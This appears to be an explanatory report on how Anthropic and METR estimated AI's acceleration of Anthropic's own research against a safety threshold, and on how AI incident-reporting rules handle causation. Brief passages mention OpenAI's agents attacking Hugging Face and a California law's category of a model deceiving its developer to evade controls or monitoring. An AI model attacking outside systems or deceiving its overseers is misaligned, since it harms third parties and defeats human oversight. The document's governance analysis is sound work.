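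## Anthropic's estimates of AI's effect on its own research, and METR's checks

Anthropic has a harder judgment to make because its staff use Claude to help develop the next versions of Claude. The company plans extra precautions if this speeds up progress enough. To decide whether it has, Anthropic must estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI's help, and it has no research department working without AI to compare with.

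### What the threshold requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists AI abilities that call for stronger precautions. One is the ability to automate research and development (R&D) in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research, which probably suits AI systems best and is the easiest field for the company to assess. Faster AI research could also lead very quickly to the other dangers in the policy, such as help with making biological weapons.

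Anthropic would cross the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI caused a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect its models to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. This faster rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

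Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together equal a 9-fold increase in computing power. At double the rate, one year has to bring two normal years of progress, equal to an 81-fold increase in computing power (9 × 9).

Once it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research and keep central logs of all critical AI development. It would use AI to search those logs for threats from employees and AI systems. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results for outside review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't commit to following them on its own. If the company underestimates AI's effect on its research, its planned precautions could come too late.

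### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. Because the models had reached the top of most of its tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey asking 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reasoned that a model that couldn't do this was far from being able to automate research as a whole.

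METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious problems with this survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. If all 16 had put it at 40%, which is far from a very low risk, the survey would still have shown that nobody expected the model to reach the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

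The wording may have encouraged low answers too. Staff were told at the start of the survey that it was a main input for deciding whether to rule out ASL-4, a stricter safety level. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor issue, but an employee who did expect to see those capabilities would have had to contradict the form to say so.

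Five of the 16 initially gave an answer above the lowest. Anthropic contacted each of them individually and reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Even friendly follow-up questions can bias a survey if they go only to people who gave high answers, or only to people who gave low ones. Suppose three employees misread a question and answer too high, while three others misread it and answer too low. If the company follows up only with those who gave high answers, it will correct the first three mistakes and leave the other three.

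One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that this counted a missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

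METR doubted that even a better survey would have been reliable, because its own trials had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. It also thought Anthropic's question was too narrow, because AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing anyone. For instance, AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose what to study.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the necessary research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but its survey was not good evidence for that conclusion.

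The review itself was not fully independent. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although it published without any redactions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August 2026 Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into Anthropic's products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic's risk report that month described the speedup in research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

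METR also read an unpublished version of the report, which was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the numbers in the unpublished version that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

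The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers couldn't tell from it whether the estimate was 1.97 or 1.3, and nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording would have told readers that Anthropic was very close to its own threshold.

Anthropic also had to decide what had caused the acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company was fairly confident that the speedup in 2025 had come from factors other than AI, but believed AI had since become a key reason the faster progress was continuing.

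In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the date the August report covered, posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The disagreement was over a close call, which the public version made look much less close.

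The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after that date. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about it.

### METR's own estimate

METR also made its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As at OpenAI, they took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models.

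The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration = yearly rise since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before October 2025

If scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, the acceleration is 1.9. The table gives METR's results.

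| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from varying choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range better shows what can be concluded from the scores alone.

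METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. A slow start can also make an acceleration look larger than it is. If scores had risen by 10 points a year in an unusually slow period but by 14 in a typical one, a rise of 19 would be an acceleration of 1.9 compared with the slow period but only about 1.4 compared with the typical one.

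METR's estimate also depends on unreleased models. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, to place unreleased and public models on the same timeline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had recently published an estimate of about 1.7, and that newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. He thinks a sceptic looking only at the public models could still argue that there had been one large jump and no lasting change of pace.

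Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. The judgment covers only tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and the team was not unanimous.

The result was higher than many experts had expected. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who had investigated OpenAI's agents, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, but people can also underestimate it.

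### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80% of it. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said that people now tried far more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to implement.

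If the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, as guessed, the pace would have risen only to 1.2 without AI. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 ÷ 1.2).

This difference matters because the policy uses both comparisons. Progress has to be double both the fastest extended rate Anthropic saw in the past and the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. If the expected rate is 1.2, progress would have to reach 2.4 to meet the second condition. However, the policy requires only that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, so Anthropic may not have intended such a strict reading. METR's estimates are too uncertain to settle the question. If the true acceleration is 3 and AI caused 80% of it, AI alone more than doubled the pace.

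### Why researchers can be 12 times faster when progress only doubles

Anthropic's staff, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October 2026. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure is not directly comparable with METR's figure of 2, because they measure different things.

AI can speed up programming much more than it speeds up research, partly because researchers spend a lot of time waiting for experiments to run. Suppose an experiment takes two days to program and ten days to run. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the experiment takes about 10.2 days instead of 12, only 15% less. The researcher can start other experiments while she waits, but they all need computing power, and some will fail however quickly she sets them up.

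Counting lines of code is a similarly flawed way to measure productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing 8 times as many lines of code per day by the second quarter of 2026, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Suppose an engineer spends half her day deciding what to write and half writing it, and each piece of code requires the same amount of deciding. If AI made the writing instant, she could spend the whole day deciding, which would only double her output.

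An eightfold increase therefore means that people are using code differently. Kwa, a researcher at METR, found two broad explanations (METR, 2026). AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster, while the extra code was worth relatively little. Or the speedup may have been smaller and the extra code more valuable. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, which shows how hard it is to infer a gain in research from even a measured increase in output.

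Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, calculating how much faster researchers would have to be for the rate of progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this assessment or see the redacted evidence. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double the rate, the combined improvement in a year has to be 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress on algorithms in one.

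Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster is only part of what they need. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally:

speed of progress on algorithms = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling this speed takes 9 times as much labour, because √9 = 3. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates that 4 to 9 times as much labour is needed. She raises this to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. By 10 times as much labour, she means that researchers work as if they had ten days for every one that passes outside, which is more useful than a team ten times as large.

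The close match between 10 and the staff poll's 12, which Cotra finds striking, is only weak support for either number. The calculation is very sensitive to the assumption that labour and computing power are equally important. Tripling the speed takes only about 5 times as much labour if labour has an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and about 39 times as much if the exponent is 0.3. A poll result of 6 or 30 would therefore also have fitted some reasonable version of the model.

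The calculation shows that the poll and METR's estimate can both be right. It also shows why a company shouldn't use individuals' working speed to decide whether it has crossed a threshold for overall progress. Anthropic made this distinction in the spring. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on its policy and its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the company did not think a fourfold productivity gain would double the rate of progress.

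### What the redactions cost readers

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its main conclusions and say which depended on hidden evidence, but it could not publish important intermediate measures, its estimates of progress on algorithms, or details of what might slow future research.

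Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help competitors do the same, which would increase the danger the policy is meant to address. The redactions would also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

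METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning. It said the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Publishing the redacted evidence would have let other researchers test METR's interpretation, though it would not have settled the question, because much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers can recalculate little beyond the benchmark results, which METR found less informative than much of what it had to leave out.

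The assessment had other limits. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

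Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them. He suggested that Congress ask for the full version. A legislature or regulator reading it in confidence could check METR's reasoning without revealing the details to Anthropic's competitors.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. On METR's central estimate, progress was twice as fast as before, and AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. This reading is reasonable, though it relies more on the comparison with past progress than on the rate Anthropic would have expected without AI.

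Anthropic was changing its position at about the same time. Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

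A day earlier, in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other also covers models Anthropic has yet to build. But someone who read only the safety report could easily have thought the company was still below the threshold.

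It is unclear whether Anthropic stood to gain or lose by making the announcement. Investors may welcome faster research, but they may worry about stricter safety measures or new regulation. Leaving the risk out of a prospectus could also expose the company to lawsuits. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if Anthropic could only lose by making it.

The policy reasonably lets Anthropic act on what it expects, because test scores improve only after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend may take precautions months too late. But outsiders can't check an expectation against past results, and the forecasts are among the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

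Anthropic could make its forecasts easier to check by giving METR dated predictions of its future models' scores and agreeing to publish them a year later, when the details would be less useful to competitors. Readers could then compare the predictions with the actual scores, which would give them some basis for deciding how much to trust the next forecast.

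## What reporting rules ask companies to decide about cause

Anthropic wrote its own threshold and decided when it had crossed it. Governments write the rules for reporting accidents, but most of these rules still require a company to report a harm only if the company thinks its system had something to do with the harm.

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain. An AI triage tool ranks her low for urgency, and a nurse looks at her and agrees. Four hours later, the woman dies in the waiting room from a torn artery.

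To decide whether the tool caused her death, the hospital has to consider whether the nurse would have ranked her higher without it, and whether faster treatment would then have saved her. If the first is 40% likely, and the second is 50% likely given the first, there is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the tool caused her death.

### Four kinds of trigger

A *causal trigger* is a reporting rule that applies only once someone judges that the system caused, or probably caused, the harm. An *event trigger* applies when a defined event occurs, whatever its cause. Some rules fall between the two and apply as soon as someone suspects the system played a part.

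| What sets off a report | Example | Report at a 20% chance? |
|---|---|---|
| An established causal link | EU AI Act, most serious incidents | No |
| A reasonable likelihood of a link | EU AI Act, as an alternative to an established link | Unclear |
| A suspicion that the system contributed | EU AI Act, for deaths; US medical device rules | Yes |
| A defined event | US crash reporting order | The chance is irrelevant |

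If the hospital has to report only deaths that the tool more likely than not caused, it can correctly leave this one out. But if 100 patients die in similar circumstances, the tool will have caused about 20 of the deaths. The hospital will have reasonably reported none of them, so the regulator will have no sign that anything is wrong.

### The AI Act, step by step

The AI Act's main incident rules cover *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes tools for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Under Article 26(5), a deployer, such as a hospital, that has identified a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the hospital takes over the provider's reporting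 duties.

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague. Because of the words "leads to", a hospital can't identify a serious incident without forming a view about what caused the harm. If the staff put the woman's death down to her artery, they have not identified a serious incident and have nothing to report.

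The provider's duty comes next. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report to the authorities immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, a suspicion is enough. There are also outer limits, counted from when the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident:

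- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days for a death
- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries

Suppose the rules are fully in force, the hospital identifies the death as a serious incident on 1 March, and it tells the provider on 2 March. If the provider suspects on 4 March that its tool caused the death, it must report immediately. Otherwise the deadline is 11 or 12 March, depending on whether it is counted from when the hospital or the provider became aware of the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later, so it doesn't need to know the cause by the deadline.

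The outer limits only partly guard against endless internal debate about cause, because they start when someone becomes aware of a *serious incident*, which by definition involves the AI. A provider that sincerely believes its tool had nothing to do with the death can argue that the 10 days never began.

After reporting, the provider must investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft gives software updates and changes to log files as examples of such alterations. This restriction would help preserve the evidence needed to rerun an incident. But it applies only after a report, so a provider that wrongly decides its tool was not the cause may install the next update as usual and lose the version that ranked the woman low.

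### What counts as an indirect cause

Under the Commission's draft, an incident causes a harm if that harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without the incident. This is the "but for" test, applied to the harm as it actually happened. Under that wording, the woman's death might count even if her artery would have killed her a week later.

The draft also covers cases in which the harm only probably would not have occurred otherwise, but it doesn't specify how probable this must be. It uses "reasonably likely" and "more probable" as if they were the same standard. A 20% chance could arguably count as reasonably likely, but it is well short of more probable than not.

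The draft is clearer about people who act on an AI's output. One of its examples of indirect causation closely resembles the triage case. A system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. In another, a hiring tool rejects qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who passed. A human decision between the AI's output and the harm therefore doesn't release the provider or the deployer from reporting, so the hospital can't avoid it by arguing that the nurse made the final decision and the tool only advised her.

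The provider could instead blame the nurse. The draft limits causation to cases where people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". Suppose the instructions told nurses to measure blood pressure before accepting a low ranking, and this nurse didn't. The provider might call that an unexpected error. It was probably foreseeable, since busy staff often trust a tool that is usually right. But the provider would be judging its own product, and it wouldn't have to report the incident if it decided the nurse's error was unexpected.

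### Which duties apply now

The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still described the guidance as a draft in August 2026, so it is best treated as one. Companies can use it to prepare, but the Commission may still change the parts about indirect causes and user error.

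Most of these duties are not yet in effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include the deployer's duty under Article 26(5). These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's own list of uses, such as hiring and triage, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product safety laws.

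Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, everything not listed as an exception has applied since 2 August 2026, so the provider's duty to report is formally in force. In practice it applies to almost nothing, because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk were postponed.

Many systems will also be exempt after those dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market will come under the high-risk requirements only if their makers substantially modify them. The exemption extends to later copies of the same product, so a provider that sells its first triage tool in November 2027 could still sell the same design to private hospitals in 2030 without a duty to report deaths under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August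 2030 even if they haven't been modified, and these may include systems in many public hospitals.

Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That should reassure companies worried about lawsuits.

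OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of that attack but might not require reports of future incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If the triage tool ran on one of these companies' models, the company might have to report the woman's death today. But it would first have to learn of the death and connect it to the model, and the AI Act does not yet require the hospital to tell anyone.

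### Medical devices

If the triage tool is legally a medical device, as many are, most of Article 73 will not apply to it. The AI Act requires providers of AI in medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft narrows this to breaches that significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale. Regularly ranking patients of one ethnic group too low could qualify, but one woman's death would not. The draft's example of a patient wrongly classified as low risk may therefore be the kind of incident that providers usually have to report under a different law.

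That law, the EU's Medical Device Regulation, has a similar trigger. Manufacturers must report a death as soon as they suspect that their device caused it, and within 10 days at most. A manufacturer that is unsure whether it has to report must do so anyway. Article 73 of the AI Act has no such rule.

The United States goes further. Under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) device reporting rules, a hospital must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days of learning that a device "may have caused or contributed to" it. The manufacturer must also report within 30 calendar days. The phrase includes user error, so the nurse's failure to measure blood pressure would not remove the duty to report. The 20% chance would be more than enough to require a report, because the hospital only has to think that the tool may have been a factor.

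A hospital still doesn't have to report if a person qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a doctor, nurse or risk manager, could reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute. But it must keep the information behind that decision on file, where an FDA inspector can find it. A wrong decision can therefore be corrected, provided that somebody at the hospital considered whether the device contributed. There will be no file if everyone assumed that the artery was the whole explanation.

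The rules also apply only if the tool is a device. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A provider that successfully claims this exemption has no duty to report deaths under these rules, however clear the causal link.

### Crashes

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, removed most of the causal judgment from its crash reporting order. As amended in June 2025, the order requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or advanced driver-assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They must report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital, within five days.

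Because of the 30-second window, a manufacturer has to report a crash even if the system handed control back to the driver one second before impact. If the order covered only crashes in which the system was on at the moment of impact, the manufacturer could say, correctly, that a human was driving, and would not have to report the crash. With the longer window, it can still make that argument after it reports.

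The order still requires some judgment about cause when the automated car hits nothing itself, such as when it swerves and forces another car into a wall. It covers such crashes if the automated car contributed to the collision or "is alleged to" have contributed. An accusation from the other driver can therefore be enough to bring a crash under the order, even if the company, which has the most to lose, disagrees.

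Even with an event trigger, a company can't report an event it doesn't know about. NHTSA warns that some manufacturers receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others rely on customers' complaints, so the first group may report more crashes without having more. The trigger also doesn't guarantee that a report is complete. Cruise filed the required report but didn't mention the dragging.

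### State laws for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about much larger dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

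The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them involve a causal judgment:

- Someone tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), steals them or gains unauthorised access to them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
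- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last kind requires no harm, so it is closer to an event trigger. But the developer still has to judge whether the model was deceptive and whether the risk rose materially.

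New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that the law will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits might catch a developer that reads the definitions too narrowly.

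All these duties fall on developers. A hospital that uses a frontier model has none, even if it is the only organisation that knows what happened. A developer that uses its own model internally is covered, and SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Where a wrong answer ends the matter

The table applies each set of rules to the woman's death. The first row assumes that the AI Act's high-risk rules are in force and cover the tool.

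| Rules | Who decides | What they decide | If they wrongly clear the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, tool is not a medical device | Hospital, then provider | Whether the ranking directly or indirectly led to the death | If the hospital is wrong, the provider may never hear of the death |
| EU medical device law | Manufacturer | Whether to suspect a causal link | No report, unless the manufacturer is unsure |
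| US medical device rules | Hospital and manufacturer, separately | Whether the tool may have been a factor | No report, but the reasons should be on file |
| A hospital version of the US crash order | Nobody | Whether a patient ranked low died within a set time | The report goes in anyway |
| State frontier laws | Developer | Whether this was a critical safety incident | No effect, because the death probably isn't reportable either way |

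The hospital's first judgment matters most because a provider rarely has another way to learn that a patient died. A nurse or doctor usually makes that judgment within hours. The patient's illness is an obvious explanation for the death, and the nurse or doctor may not know what the tool recommended. A provider's mistake is less final under the AI Act, because a hospital that has identified a serious incident must also inform the authorities directly.

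Even if the hospital and the developer agreed that the AI caused the woman's death, the state laws wouldn't require either of them to report it. One death from a bad ranking isn't a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, and a nurse who follows a mistaken recommendation hasn't lost control of the model. Excluding such deaths is reasonable for laws about catastrophic risk, but someone who hears that California requires AI companies to report "critical safety incidents" might easily assume that the requirement covers them.

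### The cost of reporting everything

Broad triggers bring in many reports that have nothing to do with AI. In its draft, the Commission defends the Act's limit to serious incidents on the grounds that authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action. The FDA, whose trigger is broad, receives more than two million device reports a year. Each report takes time to write, and a regulator without enough staff may miss the important ones.

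Suppose 100 patients a year die within two days of a low ranking from the triage tool, and the tool caused 20 of these deaths. Based on the evidence, the chance that the tool caused the death is 80% in 10 cases, 30% in 30 cases, and 5% in 60 cases. The table compares three rules, assuming that the hospitals estimate these chances perfectly and suspect the tool when the chance is at least 20%.

| Hospitals must report | Reports | Deaths the tool caused | Caused deaths missed |
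|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths the tool probably caused | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Deaths they suspect the tool caused | 40 | 17 | 3 |
| All deaths within two days of a low ranking | 100 | 20 | 0 |

Four-fifths of the reports under the event trigger are irrelevant, compared with one-fifth under the strictest rule. For a regulator with few staff, the suspicion rule looks like the best trade-off.

Rules that depend on hospitals' estimates work much less well if hospitals underestimate the tool's role. If they halve every estimate, perhaps because the illness seems to explain everything, the 80% cases become 40%, the 30% cases become 15% and the 5% cases become 2.5%. Hospitals would then report nothing under the strictest rule and only 10 deaths under the suspicion rule. The event trigger would still produce 100 reports, including all 20 deaths that the tool caused. This kind of error is quite likely, because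 staff in the US hospital studies often attributed harm from care to the patient's disease.

Event triggers miss some harms too. This one would miss a patient who died on the third day or survived with brain damage. The public may also misread the results. A newspaper could report "100 deaths linked to AI triage" even though 80 of those patients would have died anyway. A hospital that fears such headlines might drop a tool that saves more people than it harms.

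A regulator can reduce the work of reporting by asking for less in each report. The hospital could send the date, the version of the tool, its ranking and the outcome, and software could fill in most of these automatically. Investigators would then examine the most suspicious cases and a random sample of the rest. Requirements under NHTSA's order already depend on the severity of the crash. For minor crashes of driverless cars that cause more than $1,000 of damage, companies can report monthly instead of within five days.

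## How much weight a deployer's attestation can bear

Even a report filed under an event trigger usually includes the deployer's opinion about the cause. If the deployer reports that the AI did not contribute, the regulator has to decide how much to believe that claim. Doctors have a similar problem with medical tests that are sometimes wrong, and they can use Bayes' rule to combine how common a disease is with how often the test misses it and how often it gives a false alarm.

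### What denials and admissions are worth

Suppose AI caused 10% of a certain kind of incident. Deployers admit this in half of those cases, and they wrongly blame AI in 5% of the others. These rates are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Out of 1,000 incidents, the results would be:

| | AI caused it | AI did not cause it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer blames AI | 50 | 45 | 95 |
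| Deployer denies AI's role | 50 | 855 | 905 |
| **Total** | **100** | **900** | **1,000** |

Of the 905 denials, 50 are false, so a denial lowers the probability that AI caused the incident from 10% to about 5.5%. Of the 95 admissions, 50 are correct, so an admission raises it to about 53%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a denial:

P(AI caused it, given a denial) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.055

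An admission is much stronger evidence than a denial because deployers are ten times as likely to admit AI's role when AI caused the incident (50%) as when it didn't (5%), while they often deny it in both cases (50% and 95%). If deployers admit AI's role in only a tenth of the cases where it had one, a denial leaves the probability that AI caused the incident at about 9.5%, so the regulator learns almost nothing from it.

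An admission is most convincing when it harms the deployer, since few companies will volunteer to take blame they don't deserve. False admissions will be more common when they benefit the deployer, as they may when a company tells investors that AI let it cut staff. If deployers wrongly credited AI in 30% of the cases where it wasn't the cause, an admission would raise the probability that it was the cause from 10% to only 16%.

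A deployer's denial is stronger evidence if the deployer has investigated properly. Suppose a hospital compares its triage tool's rankings with every death in the emergency department, and would find and admit the tool's role nine times out of ten. Its denial then lowers the probability that the tool played a role from 10% to about 1.2%. A second denial, from the tool's provider, gives the regulator more evidence only if the provider investigated for itself instead of repeating the hospital's account.

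The starting probability matters too. If there is a 50% chance, based on the logs, that the AI was responsible, and the deployer admits half of the cases its AI caused, a denial lowers that chance only to 34%.

### Checking a random sample

A regulator can estimate how often reports are false by picking some at random and checking them against the deployer's records. As with New York's blank layoff forms, a clean result sets an upper limit. If p is the share of reports that are false, the limit after n clean audits, at 95% confidence, is:

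(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With no contradictions in 30 audits, the rate of false reports is probably below 10%, and with none in 300 it is probably below 1%. If the auditors find one false report among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

Finding no false denials in 30 audits is weaker evidence of a deployer's reliability than it sounds. In the example above, 5.5% of denials are false, yet a random sample of 30 denials has an 18% chance of containing no false ones. A sample of 300 would contain about 17 on average.

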